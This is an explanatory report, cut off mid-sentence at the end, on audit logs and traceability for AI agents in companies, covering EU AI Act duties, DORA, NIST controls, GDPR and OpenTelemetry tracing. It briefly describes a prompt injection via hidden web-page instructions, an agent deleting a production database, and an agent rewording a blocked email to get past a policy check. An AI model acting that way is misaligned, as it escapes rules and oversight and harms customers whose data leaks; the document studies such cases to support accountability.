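# Audit logs, traceability and runtime evidence for AI systems in companies

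## AI agents in companies and the records they leave

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It may query a database, edit a file, call another company's service or send a message. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can make mistakes that change things outside the conversation. One agent, for example, deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS. People usually investigate such errors using an audit log, which is a record of security-relevant events that a company keeps so that someone who was not present can establish what happened.

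Long before they used AI agents, companies kept audit logs of who signed in, who changed a permission and which program moved which sum of money. Much of that practice carries over to agents, and the parts that don't carry over fail because of how agents work.

### How widely companies run agents

Nobody has a good count of the companies using AI agents. The official surveys ask about AI in general, and the surveys that ask about agents reach narrower groups. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper of the US Census Bureau, puts the share of US firms using AI in some business function at 18% between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% weighted by employment. The Bureau had just widened its question from AI in producing goods or services to AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so older figures make a poor comparison. Britain's Office for National Statistics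 (ONS) reports that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, but its list of technologies doesn't include agents. In Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 28.2% of AI-using businesses reported using "virtual agents or chat bots", a category that presumably includes scripted help windows. Results also depend heavily on the survey method. The ONS cites a survey of senior executives in which around 78% of US firms reported using at least one AI technology.

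The best recent figures on agents specifically come from finance and large companies. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 52% of the financial firms surveyed were adopting agentic AI, with 29% piloting it and 23% further along. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a McKinsey survey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year before. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Agents look rare in small and medium-sized firms. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) covers some 2,000 such firms that the OECD reached through online platforms. Of these, 61% used AI, mostly off-the-shelf tools for isolated tasks. The two classes of firm that combined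 complex, tailored tools, including agents, came to 5% and 3.6%. The sample is not representative, and the true figures may be even lower because every firm in it already did business on a digital platform.

Agents that companies run in production can be fairly limited. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about agents in software engineering. They placed the production practices at levels 1 to 3 of a six-level maturity scale, though participants at four companies described experiments beyond level 3. A 2025 survey of 306 practitioners, summarised in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), found that 68% of production agents executed at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. The ten-step figure will probably become outdated sooner than the other findings here. Longer runs produce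 longer records, and fewer people watch those runs as they happen.

### One run, step by step

The position paper *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company's agent that looks up customer records, queries an outside service, then writes and sends an email on behalf of a human operator. A day later, the recipient complains that the email revealed private information.

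Suppose the operator works in customer service and types, "Reply to Ms Berg about her late order." That instruction begins a run, which is one execution of an agent on one task, from the first instruction to the last action.

The harness is the software between the operator and the model. It builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and usually writes the record of the run. The input combines the operator's request with the company's standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the conversation so far and perhaps some retrieved documents. In its guidance on observability for AI systems, Microsoft calls this "assembled context" and contrasts it with the input to a traditional service, which has known bounds and a fixed format. If a customer's email is pasted into the context, the model receives it as text alongside the company's instructions.

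The model then produces output, which may include both prose and a tool call. A tool call is a structured text request that names a tool and gives its arguments, here a lookup in the customer database under the surname Berg. The harness, not the model, reads this text and queries the database, using a credential that the database accepts. In a later inquiry, the tool call therefore proves only that the model produced the request. Other components hold the record of whether the lookup took place.

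The database returns two customers named Berg. The harness adds both records to the context and calls the model again. The model outputs a tool call for the parcel's status, and the harness fetches it from the courier's service and adds it to the context. The model then drafts a reply and calls the email tool, and the harness sends the message. The email goes to the right Ms Berg but includes the other Ms Berg's home address. In the final round, the model outputs no tool call, only a sentence for the operator saying that the reply has been sent. The run ends without any step having produced an error.

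In real deployments, an agent may also hand part of the task to a second agent, or load a packaged procedure (often called a skill) that someone outside the company wrote. The basic loop stays the same. The model takes in context and produces output, the output calls a tool, and the result goes into the context for the next round.

### Which components can write something down

At least five components take part in the run above, and each has a different view of it.

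| Component | What it can record of the email | What its record lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The instruction, the assembled context, each model output, each tool call with its arguments and result | What another system did after accepting a request |
| Model provider, the company that serves the model | The text it received and returned, the model version, the time | Whether the harness carried out a tool call |
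| Gateway, a checkpoint that relays requests to models or tools | Each request that passed through it, and whether it let the request pass | Any action that took another route |
| Identity system | Which account signed in, which credential it received and with what permissions | What the holder did with the credential afterwards |
| Target system, here the customer database and the mail server | The query and the account that made it; the message, its recipient and the time | The instruction behind the request, and often the person behind the account |

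The middle column lists what each component can record, but components often record less. For example, many databases log changes but don't log reads unless an administrator turns that on, and the second address entered the context through a read.

The harness has by far the fullest view, and most teams start with its record. But it is also part of the system under investigation, and its own log will not show whether an entry is missing or wrong. An independent record, which is a record of the same run made by another component such as the gateway or the target system, can reveal these errors. For example, the mail server's copy of the message establishes what Ms Berg received, regardless of what the harness logged.

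The model is not in the table because it keeps no log. If someone asks it afterwards why it included the address, its answer is new text, generated from whatever context the harness supplies at that time.

### Logs, traces and evidence

Engineers use several terms for records of running software, often loosely. The broadest is "application log", a stream of messages that developers choose to write, mainly to help them operate and repair the program. A typical line is "Email tool returned success in 340 ms". Developers are free to change these messages from one release to the next and to delete old ones when storage runs short.

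An audit log is for a reader who was absent, may come from outside the team and may not take the team's word for what happened. It therefore needs stable fields, an identifiable actor for each event and some protection against later editing. *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a TechTarget article for chief information security officers, advises that for compliance purposes the record should be immutable, with additions as the only permitted change. In practice, many files called "audit logs" are stored in an ordinary database table that an administrator can edit.

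A trace is the linked record of a run, and a span is one timed step in it. The trace of the email run would hold a span for each model call, one for the database lookup, one for the courier and one for the sending, all in order and joined by a common identifier. Traces are excellent for finding the step at which a run went wrong, but they have gaps as evidence. Some gaps are deliberate. Teams commonly keep only a sample of traces, or cut long texts short, because a sample is usually enough for debugging. Another gap comes from the format, since, as Nian and colleagues point out, a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on. In the email run, the trace would show that the lookup came before the email and that the email contains the wrong address, but the investigator would have to infer that the address came from the lookup and not from an attached document.

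Observability is the ability to tell what a system is doing from the data it emits, mainly to operate and debug it. These data are conventionally logs, traces and metrics (running measurements such as response time and error rate). Microsoft keeps all three for AI systems but changes their contents. For example, it adds prompts and responses to the logs, and counts of tokens and agent turns to the metrics.

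Any record becomes evidence when somebody relies on it to settle a question. Its weight depends on who wrote it, what it omits and who could have altered it since. A plain application log from the mail server may be better evidence than a polished trace from the harness.

### What ordinary logging takes for granted

Conventional logs can be terse because programmers wrote every path in advance, and the source code supplies the missing detail. If a line reads "refund issued", an engineer can open the program and see that the refund function runs only after a check on the order. Microsoft similarly describes traditional services as responding to structured requests with predefined logic, whereas an agent decides what to do next as it runs. The harness's code doesn't show why a surname lookup led to a particular email, because it contains only a loop that calls the model, executes the actions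 in its output, and repeats. The choice of path exists only in that run's context and output, so it is lost if nobody records them.

Engineers also investigate failures in ordinary software by running it again on the same input to reproduce the problem. This is harder with an agent because a language model's output can differ between runs on identical input. The original conditions are also hard to recreate, since by the next morning the courier's status page has changed, somebody may have corrected the customer record, and the provider may have updated the model. A log entry such as "customer record retrieved", with a pointer to the record, is enough for a program that can be rerun on stored data. For an agent, the investigator needs the content as it was at that moment, which makes the log larger and fills it with personal data.

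When an AI agent acts, the account name in a log may not show who was responsible. In conventional logs, a credential usually belonged to a person whom an investigator could contact, or to a program that did one known thing. Agents often act through a service account shared by many runs, so the database's log records the agent's account but no person. Others use the operator's own credential, and the log then attributes to the operator a query that the operator never saw. Nian and colleagues describe responsibility in real deployments as a chain from user to agent to skill to tool to service, possibly with a human approval along the way. A log that identifies only the immediate executor omits the rest of this chain.

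Monitoring looks for errors, but an agent can do serious harm without causing one. In a scenario that Microsoft describes, an email agent asks a research agent to look something up on the web. The page contains hidden instructions, which the research agent passes back as trusted input, and the email agent then forwards sensitive documents to people who should not have them. Every request succeeds and every health measure stays normal. Some attacks also unfold over many turns of a conversation, each harmless by itself, so Microsoft recommends using one stable identifier for the whole conversation.

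Some of the problems that agents create for record-keeping are old. Large distributed systems have long produced failures that nobody could reproduce, and shared service accounts troubled auditors well before language models existed. These problems used to be exceptions, but with agents they are normal. Microsoft, which sells monitoring products for agents and has no obvious reason to play the problem down, concludes that in most cases teams can handle agents by extending well-known instrumentation practices.

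### Three questions about one email

Nian and colleagues argue that a complaint about an AI agent's email raises three central questions: what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They judge that nobody can answer these questions with confidence in most deployed agent systems.

A short log can fail to answer these seemingly simple questions, as an example from Nian and colleagues shows. Suppose the record contains complete entries for the database lookup and the sent email, but omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check (a mechanical test of an action against a written rule) blocked it, that the agent retried with altered wording, and that a person approved the second attempt. From this record, an auditor cannot tell a clean execution from a retry that got round the rule. The missing approval also affects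 the third question, because a person reviewed the message and allowed it to be sent.

Accountability, auditability and auditing are distinct, though everyday usage conflates them. Accountability is the goal, which a company reaches when an auditor can establish whether the system followed policy and who is responsible for any breach. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to establish this. Auditing is the process of using that evidence to determine what happened, whether it was allowed and who is responsible. An audit can therefore fail because the system left too little trustworthy evidence, and a company may also have an auditable system that nobody has ever audited.

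The paper sets out five conditions for auditability. The record must let an auditor recover the actions that matter, cover the whole run (including retries and approvals), contain the fields that each policy depends on, preserve the chain of responsibility, and carry some guarantee that nobody has altered it. According to the paper, any one of these conditions can fail while the other four are met. For example, a log may note that the agent called the database but omit the query and the data that came back, so no one can reconstruct the action.

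Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is very nearly true by definition, since they define accountability as what an auditor can determine and auditability as the evidence needed to determine it. In the ordinary sense of "accountable", the claim is too strong. The company may well have to answer to both Ms Bergs whether or not it kept a log, and a court or regulator can find against it based on the email alone. Without a log, though, the company cannot find out whether the fault lay in the surname lookup, the model, a missing rule or the colleague who clicked "approve", and it cannot be sure how many other customers received such an email.

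## Which laws, standards and contracts require records

Few laws mention AI agents by name. A company's duty to keep records about an agent usually depends on what it uses the agent for, what data the agent handles, the company's industry and what it has promised its customers. Two agents built on the same model and harness can fall under quite different rules, so a team has to work out its duties for each use.

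The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, contains a logging duty written for AI. That duty covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, and it doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Older rules on security, health data and finance already apply, and they matter more for most agents.

### Which systems the AI Act counts as high-risk

The European Commission's text of *Article 6* classifies AI systems as high-risk in two cases. In the first, the AI is a safety component of a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act (medical devices, for instance), or is itself such a product, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. In the second, the AI has a use listed in Annex III. The list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes only specific uses within eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education,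 employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections.

Most company agents are on neither list. The agent that answered Ms Berg about her parcel is not high-risk, and neither is one that summarises contracts or writes code. Classification depends on a system's intended purpose, not its permissions. The Act therefore does not require logging for an agent that can delete a production database, unless the agent is a safety component of, for example, critical digital infrastructure.

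Even a listed use can be exempt from the logging requirement if the system poses no significant risk of harm and fits one of four descriptions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. A system that profiles people can never use this exemption. The provider must document why the system is exempt before it goes on the market and must register it in an EU database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration, but the legislators kept it in a simplified form, according to the law firm Cooley.

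Legislators narrowed the test for products in 2026. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that AI that only assists users or makes a service more efficient is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. The European Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines with examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, and released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation in May.

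### What the system must log, and for how long

Secondary texts sometimes garble Article 12, so the exact wording is worth having. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. The second paragraph asks for a level of traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose. To that end, the logging must be able to capture events relevant to:

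- identifying situations that may result in the system presenting a risk, or in a substantial modification (roughly, a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose)
- the provider's monitoring of the system after it goes on the market
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation.

The third paragraph has the only list of fields in the article: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, and is not a general minimum for AI systems.

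For every other high-risk system, Article 12 prescribes no fields and doesn't mention prompts, tool calls, credentials or approvals. This has some merit, since a list drafted with scoring models in mind would probably have missed tool calls. But the provider must decide what is "appropriate", and may not learn that it decided wrongly until an authority asks for a record that doesn't exist.

Article 12 governs what the system is able to record. Article 19 (reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*) requires providers to keep the resulting logs, and Article 26(6) (in the European Commission's text of *Article 26*) requires the same of deployers on nearly identical terms. Both must keep the automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions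 keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires of them.

Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control. This limit matters for agents because a company may control the harness's log but have no access to the log kept by the company that serves the model. Six months is also short for some harms, since a person wrongly refused a loan may take longer than that to suspect that a machine was involved.

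### Reporting a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's text of *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report such an incident to the authority of the member state where the incident happened. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has at most 15 days, counted from when it (or in some cases the deployer) learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement".

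A company that starts collecting records only after an incident will struggle to work out within fifteen days whether an agent caused it, though Article 73 allows an incomplete first report followed by a full one. The deployer must tell the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, the reporting rules apply to the deployer instead.

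Under one provision, the provider must tell the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Engineers who see an agent misbehave tend to reword its instructions and run it again, which the provision appears to forbid until the authorities have been told. Switching the agent off or working on a copy seems safe.

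The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains that the reports should give authorities early warning of harmful patterns and make providers accountable for them. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft also contains a reporting template and covers the overlap with reporting duties under other EU laws.

### The dates, and an oddity in them

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them, chiefly because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. Articles 12, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products. The wording of Article 12 did not change, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's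 *Article 12* shows.

A system already on the market or in service by the relevant date stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A company might reword an agent's instructions every week and replace the underlying model twice a year, and the amended text doesn't make clear whether either is a significant change of design. If the company relies on the grace period, a regulator may disagree that it still applies.

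The European Union postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 73, which covers incident reports, is in Chapter IX and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The rules that make a system high-risk are among those postponed, so Article 73 probably doesn't apply to any system before December 2027. A cautious provider might want a lawyer to confirm this.

The same regulation changed who receives some of the reports. If one company or group developed both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, its reports on high-risk systems go to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor. There are exceptions, including certain systems provided by financial institutions. The AI Office can order a company under its supervision to retain data and documents, and can fine it for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company that has no log and answers the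 AI Office's questions from memory therefore also risks a fine.

### Two standards, neither finished

Article 12 is so general that the detail will have to come from technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Two documents matter for logging. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, as the technical foundation and the European one, prEN 18229-1, as the link between that foundation and the Act.

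ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, sets out common capabilities, requirements and a supporting information model for logging events in AI systems. It assumes that the company also runs a risk management system. It reached the final-draft stage in spring 2026, and the StandICT catalogue of standards lists it as a final draft.

The European document is further behind. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027. If it is published on time, providers will have about six months before the first deadline.

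The draft is already useful because it defines "traceability". The automatic logs must let someone reconstruct how the system was functioning, well enough for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. For an agent, this surely means recording which model version and instructions were in use. But the definition covers less than the three questions Nian and colleagues ask, since a log could meet it without identifying the employee who started the run or the manager who approved it.

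Two other parts of the CEN draft are relevant to agents. It defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur, which would cover an approval that was never given, and it requires providers to match their logging to the harm they foresee. If that harm is irreversible, providers must keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it, which could easily take more than six months. The draft also requires providers to keep reassessing which events they log.

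### Rules that already apply

None of the older rules was written with language models in mind, but most apply to any information system, and an agent is one.

American security teams usually work from NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls published by the US standards institute NIST. Federal agencies must use it, and many of their suppliers meet it through contracts. Five of its audit controls matter most here:

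- **AU-2** has the organisation decide which events to log.
- **AU-3** fixes the content of a record: what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and who or what was involved.
- **AU-9** protects logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, alteration and deletion.
- **AU-10** calls for evidence that a person, or a process acting for a person, cannot plausibly deny having performed an action.
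- **AU-12** has the chosen components actually generate the records.

AU-10's wording fits AI agents quite well, though it was written for ordinary programs. It is the hardest of the five controls to meet with a shared service account, and NIST's baselines require it only for high-impact systems. AU-3 is more specific than anything in Article 12 of the AI Act, and applying it to every tool call is a reasonable starting point for a team that has no other.

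In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule requires healthcare organisations and their contractors to have mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic patient information. The rule does not specify which fields a log must contain. Companies tend to forget that they must examine the activity as well as record it. The rule applies to a hospital's AI agent looking up a patient just as it does to a nurse's terminal.

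Two EU laws on operational security set much shorter reporting deadlines than the AI Act. DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. They must record all IT incidents and report the major ones. The first notice is due within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm learns of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of that notice, and a final one about a month later. NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, covers larger organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. It requires an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the notification. Banks follow DORA's reporting rules instead of those in NIS2.

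Long-standing financial record-keeping rules apply whether a person or an AI system does the work. EU investment firms must keep records of client orders and related communications for five years, or seven if the regulator asks. US broker-dealers must keep many records for three or six years under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4. They must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or with an audit trail from which the original can be recreated. If an AI agent writes to a client about a trade, its message probably belongs in the same archive as a human broker's.

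Finally, data protection law can both require a record and limit it. The email that disclosed the other Ms Berg's home address was a personal data breach under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The company has 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put her at risk, and it must document the breach either way. But the GDPR also forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. The full context of every run is mostly other people's data, so a company in Europe cannot lawfully log everything and keep it forever.

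### Official guidance on agents

Regulators have begun to publish documents specifically about AI agents, but most so far are not binding. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI. It advises companies to limit what an agent can access, keep named people accountable for it, and monitor it after launch. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of agents, which also covers auditing and non-repudiation. The paper was a request for comments on a possible project and sets no requirements for companies.

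In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover AI agents. FINRA, which oversees US broker-dealers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that multi-step reasoning by agents can make outcomes hard to trace. The report creates no new duty, but an examiner may well ask a firm how it responded to the warning.

EU law has no separate set of rules for agents. The 2026 amendment does use the phrase "Agentic AI", but in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess conformity, under "other emerging AI technologies".

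### What a certificate tells a customer

Many companies first encounter a logging requirement in a contract. A large customer may ask for a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before it signs, and may also write logging and audit rights into the agreement. The report and certificate are worth having, but neither is evidence about any particular agent run.

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, confidentiality, processing integrity or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, which the accountant tests largely by sampling. A clean Type 2 report is therefore decent evidence that a supplier restricts access to its logs and reviews them. However, the supplier decides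 which systems the report covers, and may leave out a new agent product. The report can also exclude subcontractors, such as the company that serves the model. Customers should read the system description before the opinion, because it sets out what the report covers.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for management systems that covers how an organisation sets policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems in its work with AI. Its annex includes a control on event logs, but an organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in a document called the statement of applicability. The certificate alone doesn't show which controls the organisation left out or whether it complies with the AI Act. Ireland's standards body published its edition, NSAI's *Information technology* (2026), in April 2026 with the reminder that only standards cited in the Official Journal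 give a presumption of conformity.

### One bank, two agents

Suppose a bank in the EU has built two agents on the same commercial model. One screens consumer loan applications. It gathers an applicant's documents, checks income and debts, and recommends a decision to a loan officer. The other works for the bank's engineers, writing code, running tests and deploying changes to internal systems.

The loan agent is high-risk because Annex III covers AI intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons. An agent that screened only companies would not be covered. The loan agent also detects fraud, which Annex III exempts, but according to the law firm William Fry, the Commission's draft guidelines accept this exemption only where the fraud function is properly a separate system with its own purpose. The exemption for AI that merely prepares a human's assessment almost certainly doesn't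 apply either, because evaluating a person's economic situation by automated means is profiling, which rules out that exemption.

DORA requires the bank to record, test, assess and approve every change to its information systems, including changes the coding agent writes. This applies even though Annex III of the EU AI Act doesn't list the agent.

| Duty | Loan-screening agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
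| Automatic event logs (AI Act, Article 12) | From 2 December 2027 | None |
| Keeping those logs (AI Act, Articles 19 and 26) | As part of the bank's financial-law documentation | None |
| Serious-incident report (AI Act, Article 73) | Within 15 days; sooner in the gravest cases | None |
| Major-incident report (DORA) | Within 4 hours of classification, 24 of awareness | The same |
| Record of system changes (DORA) | Changes made to the agent | Changes made to the agent, and every change it makes |
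| Personal data breach (GDPR) | Within 72 hours, unless a risk is unlikely | The same, if its work exposes personal data |

Because the bank built the loan agent and uses it under its own name, it has the duties of both provider and deployer. If it had bought the agent, it would normally be only the deployer. As a deployer, it must also tell applicants that it uses such a system. If the agent turned out to be unlawfully rejecting applicants because of their ethnic origin, that would breach fundamental-rights law and therefore be a serious incident, which the bank would have up to 15 days to report. If the coding agent brought down the payment system on a Friday evening, the AI Act would not apply to the outage, but the bank might have to send its supervisor a first notice before Saturday morning.

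The coding agent's status can also change without a change to its code. Its logs record in detail what each engineer asked for, accepted and rejected. If a manager used an AI system to rate the engineers from those logs, the rating system would be high-risk, because Annex III includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The bank would have to tell the engineers and their representatives before using it.

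## What to record in each run and where to capture it

Article 12 of the AI Act names no fields for most high-risk systems, and most company agents fall outside it anyway, so a team has to choose its own. A practical way to choose is to start from the finding that an auditor may one day have to defend. Nian and colleagues write that finding as a verdict with five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it happened, ν is the result under a stated policy (comply or violate), r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is the guarantee that nobody has altered the record. Each of the paper's five conditions for auditability supplies one part. A full verdict on the email to Ms Berg might be that the agent sent it on its second attempt, after a block, and broke the rule against disclosing another customer's data; that one employee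 requested it and another approved it; and that the records have a valid signature.

### From the verdict to the fields

In the paper's formal model, every step of a run has a type, an input, an output, a time and a context, which includes approvals and the chain of callers. For a tool call, the input is the arguments and the output is the result or error, and the log must contain both in full.

The record of a model call should hold the whole input context as the model received it, after any trimming or summarising by the harness. Most harnesses resend the earlier context with each call, so a log that saves every call in full stores the same text many times. If each of ten calls adds 2,000 tokens (word fragments), that log holds 110,000 tokens. It needs only 20,000 if it stores each piece of text once and lists, in order, which pieces each call contained.

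The record should include the model name requested, the version that ran and the settings. The version is needed because a provider can point the same name at a newer one. It should also include the versions of the company's standing instructions and tool list, since a change to either can alter the agent's behaviour as much as a new model would.

The part most often missing from logs is context, which includes retries, errors, approvals and refusals. Recording only "refused" is too vague. For example, the model may have declined to send an email, a policy check may have blocked it, or the mail system may have rejected the credential. An engineer would fix a different component in each case.

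Nian and colleagues also point out that missing entries are ambiguous. If the log has no approval, the action may not have been approved, or the approval may not have been recorded. They suggest that logs may need explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, but they treat the problem as open. An easy partial remedy is to have every policy check write an entry, even when it finds nothing.

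When an auditor tests a rule against a record, the record may comply with the rule, violate it or leave the question undecidable. If a rule requires approval before an email goes out and the log has no field for approvals, the question is undecidable, no matter how many events the log holds. The paper proves this as a proposition but acknowledges that it is not a deep result. This matters in practice because nobody can add the field afterwards if no surviving record contains the information.

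*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed existing agent logs through an automatic rule checker. Those logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

To show who was responsible, the log should record who started the run, which credential was used for each action and who approved it. Each entry should have a seal so that later changes can be detected. Each entry should also have a timestamp, a sequence number and a run identifier. Timestamps alone can put steps in the wrong order, because the clocks on two machines can differ by more than the time between two steps.

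### One email, two logs

In this version of the email run, a policy check blocks the agent's first draft and a colleague approves the second. Many harnesses would leave something like this:

```
10:02  customer lookup   ok
10:02  courier status    ok
10:02  email sent        ok
```

The log is accurate but almost useless for the complaint. A sufficient log of the same run could look like the example below, which uses invented names and numbers. Each entry also includes the run identifier and a seal.

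| No. | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11.04 | Run r-4127 begins. Employee e-318 asks: "Reply to Ms Berg about her late order." Instructions version 57, tool list version 12 |
| 2 | 10:02:13.90 | Model call 1: model requested, version that answered, settings, reference to the full input. Output: look up surname "Berg" |
| 3 | 10:02:14.12 | Customer lookup, using account svc-mail. Result: customers 20417 and 33950, with a reference to both records as returned |
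| 4 | 10:02:16.75 | Model call 2. Output: get the status of parcel 8861 |
| 5 | 10:02:21.80 | Courier request, attempt 1. Result: timeout |
| 6 | 10:02:22.31 | Courier request, attempt 2. Result: delayed until Thursday; courier's request number |
| 7 | 10:02:27.40 | Model call 3. Output: send draft A to customer 20417 |
| 8 | 10:02:27.41 | Policy check, rule mail-7, version 3 (no customer number except the recipient's). Result: blocked, because draft A contains 33950 |
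| 9 | 10:02:33.02 | Model call 4; the input includes the block message. Output: send draft B, which omits the number but keeps the address |
| 10 | 10:02:33.03 | Policy check. Rule mail-7: pass. Rule mail-2, version 1 (a person must approve any email containing a postal address): held |
| 11 | 10:02:41.55 | Employee e-205 approves draft B. The approval screen showed the draft but not the customer records |
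| 12 | 10:02:41.90 | Email tool sends draft B, using account svc-mail. The mail server accepts it as message m-77103 |
| 13 | 10:02:44.10 | Model call 5. Output: a sentence telling the employee that the reply has gone out. Run ends |

The entries for model calls 2 to 5 have the same fields as the entry for call 1. An investigator can now see that the search used only a surname, that it returned two people, and that the second draft passed the rule on customer numbers but still disclosed the address. The approver had less than nine seconds to decide and could not tell whose address it was.

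| Missing field | What the company can no longer establish |
|---|---|
| Input as the model received it | Whether the second address came from the lookup, an attachment or the instructions |
| Model and configuration versions | Whether a recent change caused the error, and which other runs used the same versions |
| Tool arguments and results | That the surname matched two customers; the lookup simply looks successful |
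| Blocked draft and retry | That the agent reworded a message which a rule had stopped |
| Rule and its version | Whether the rule existed in that form on that day |
| Approver, and what the screen showed | Whether a person accepted the disclosure knowingly |
| Errors and repeated attempts | Nothing important here, but with a payment tool this gap could hide a double payment |
| Exact times | That the approval came before the email, and how long the approver took |
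| Run identifier and the mail server's message number | Which of the hundreds of messages from the same account belongs to this run |

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

Few teams need to design their own trace format. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, maintains a common format for traces, metrics and logs, along with libraries that produce them. Its conventions for generative AI standardize field names so that different vendors' tools can read the same trace.

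OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* walks through a trace with a top-level `invoke_agent` span for the agent's work. Under it are a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists fields including the agent's version, a conversation identifier, the model requested, the model that generated the response and the type of any error. These spans and fields cover a good part of the schema above, and several coding agents already export data in OpenTelemetry's format.

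A calling program links its spans to those of the program it calls by sending the trace's identifier and its current span's identifier, usually in a request header. If the customer database sits behind a service that reads this header, the service's spans appear beneath the agent's lookup. The courier's systems will probably ignore the header and the trace will stop there, which is why the sufficient log keeps the courier's request number and the mail server's message number. The header doesn't authenticate anyone, since any caller can copy or invent one.

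By default, the conventions leave out prompts, model outputs and tool arguments. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) gives the setting as `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_CONTENT`, with the default value `NO_CONTENT`. This default is sound because prompts contain personal data, many storage systems limit the size of a field, and a tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than the company's own database. But a team that installs the libraries and changes nothing gets a tidier version of the three-line log, with token counts. For production, the specification suggests uploading the content to separate storage. This also suits an audit log because the company can restrict access to the text while still showing that the step took place.

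Two details can mislead an auditor. OpenTelemetry warns that the provider field may not match the company that served the model, because many services imitate OpenAI's interface and the recorded provider is only a best guess. Holloran notes that one span should cover a model call and its automatic retries, because response times otherwise look better than they are. Combining retries this way does little harm for model calls, since a failed request normally has no outside effect. But if a team records its email tool the same way, the trace may not show that a message was sent twice, so each attempt at an action needs its own entry.

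Sources from mid-2026 disagree on whether the conventions are stable. Business Tech Navigator reports that OpenTelemetry's working group has released a stable specification. The evidence against this is much better:

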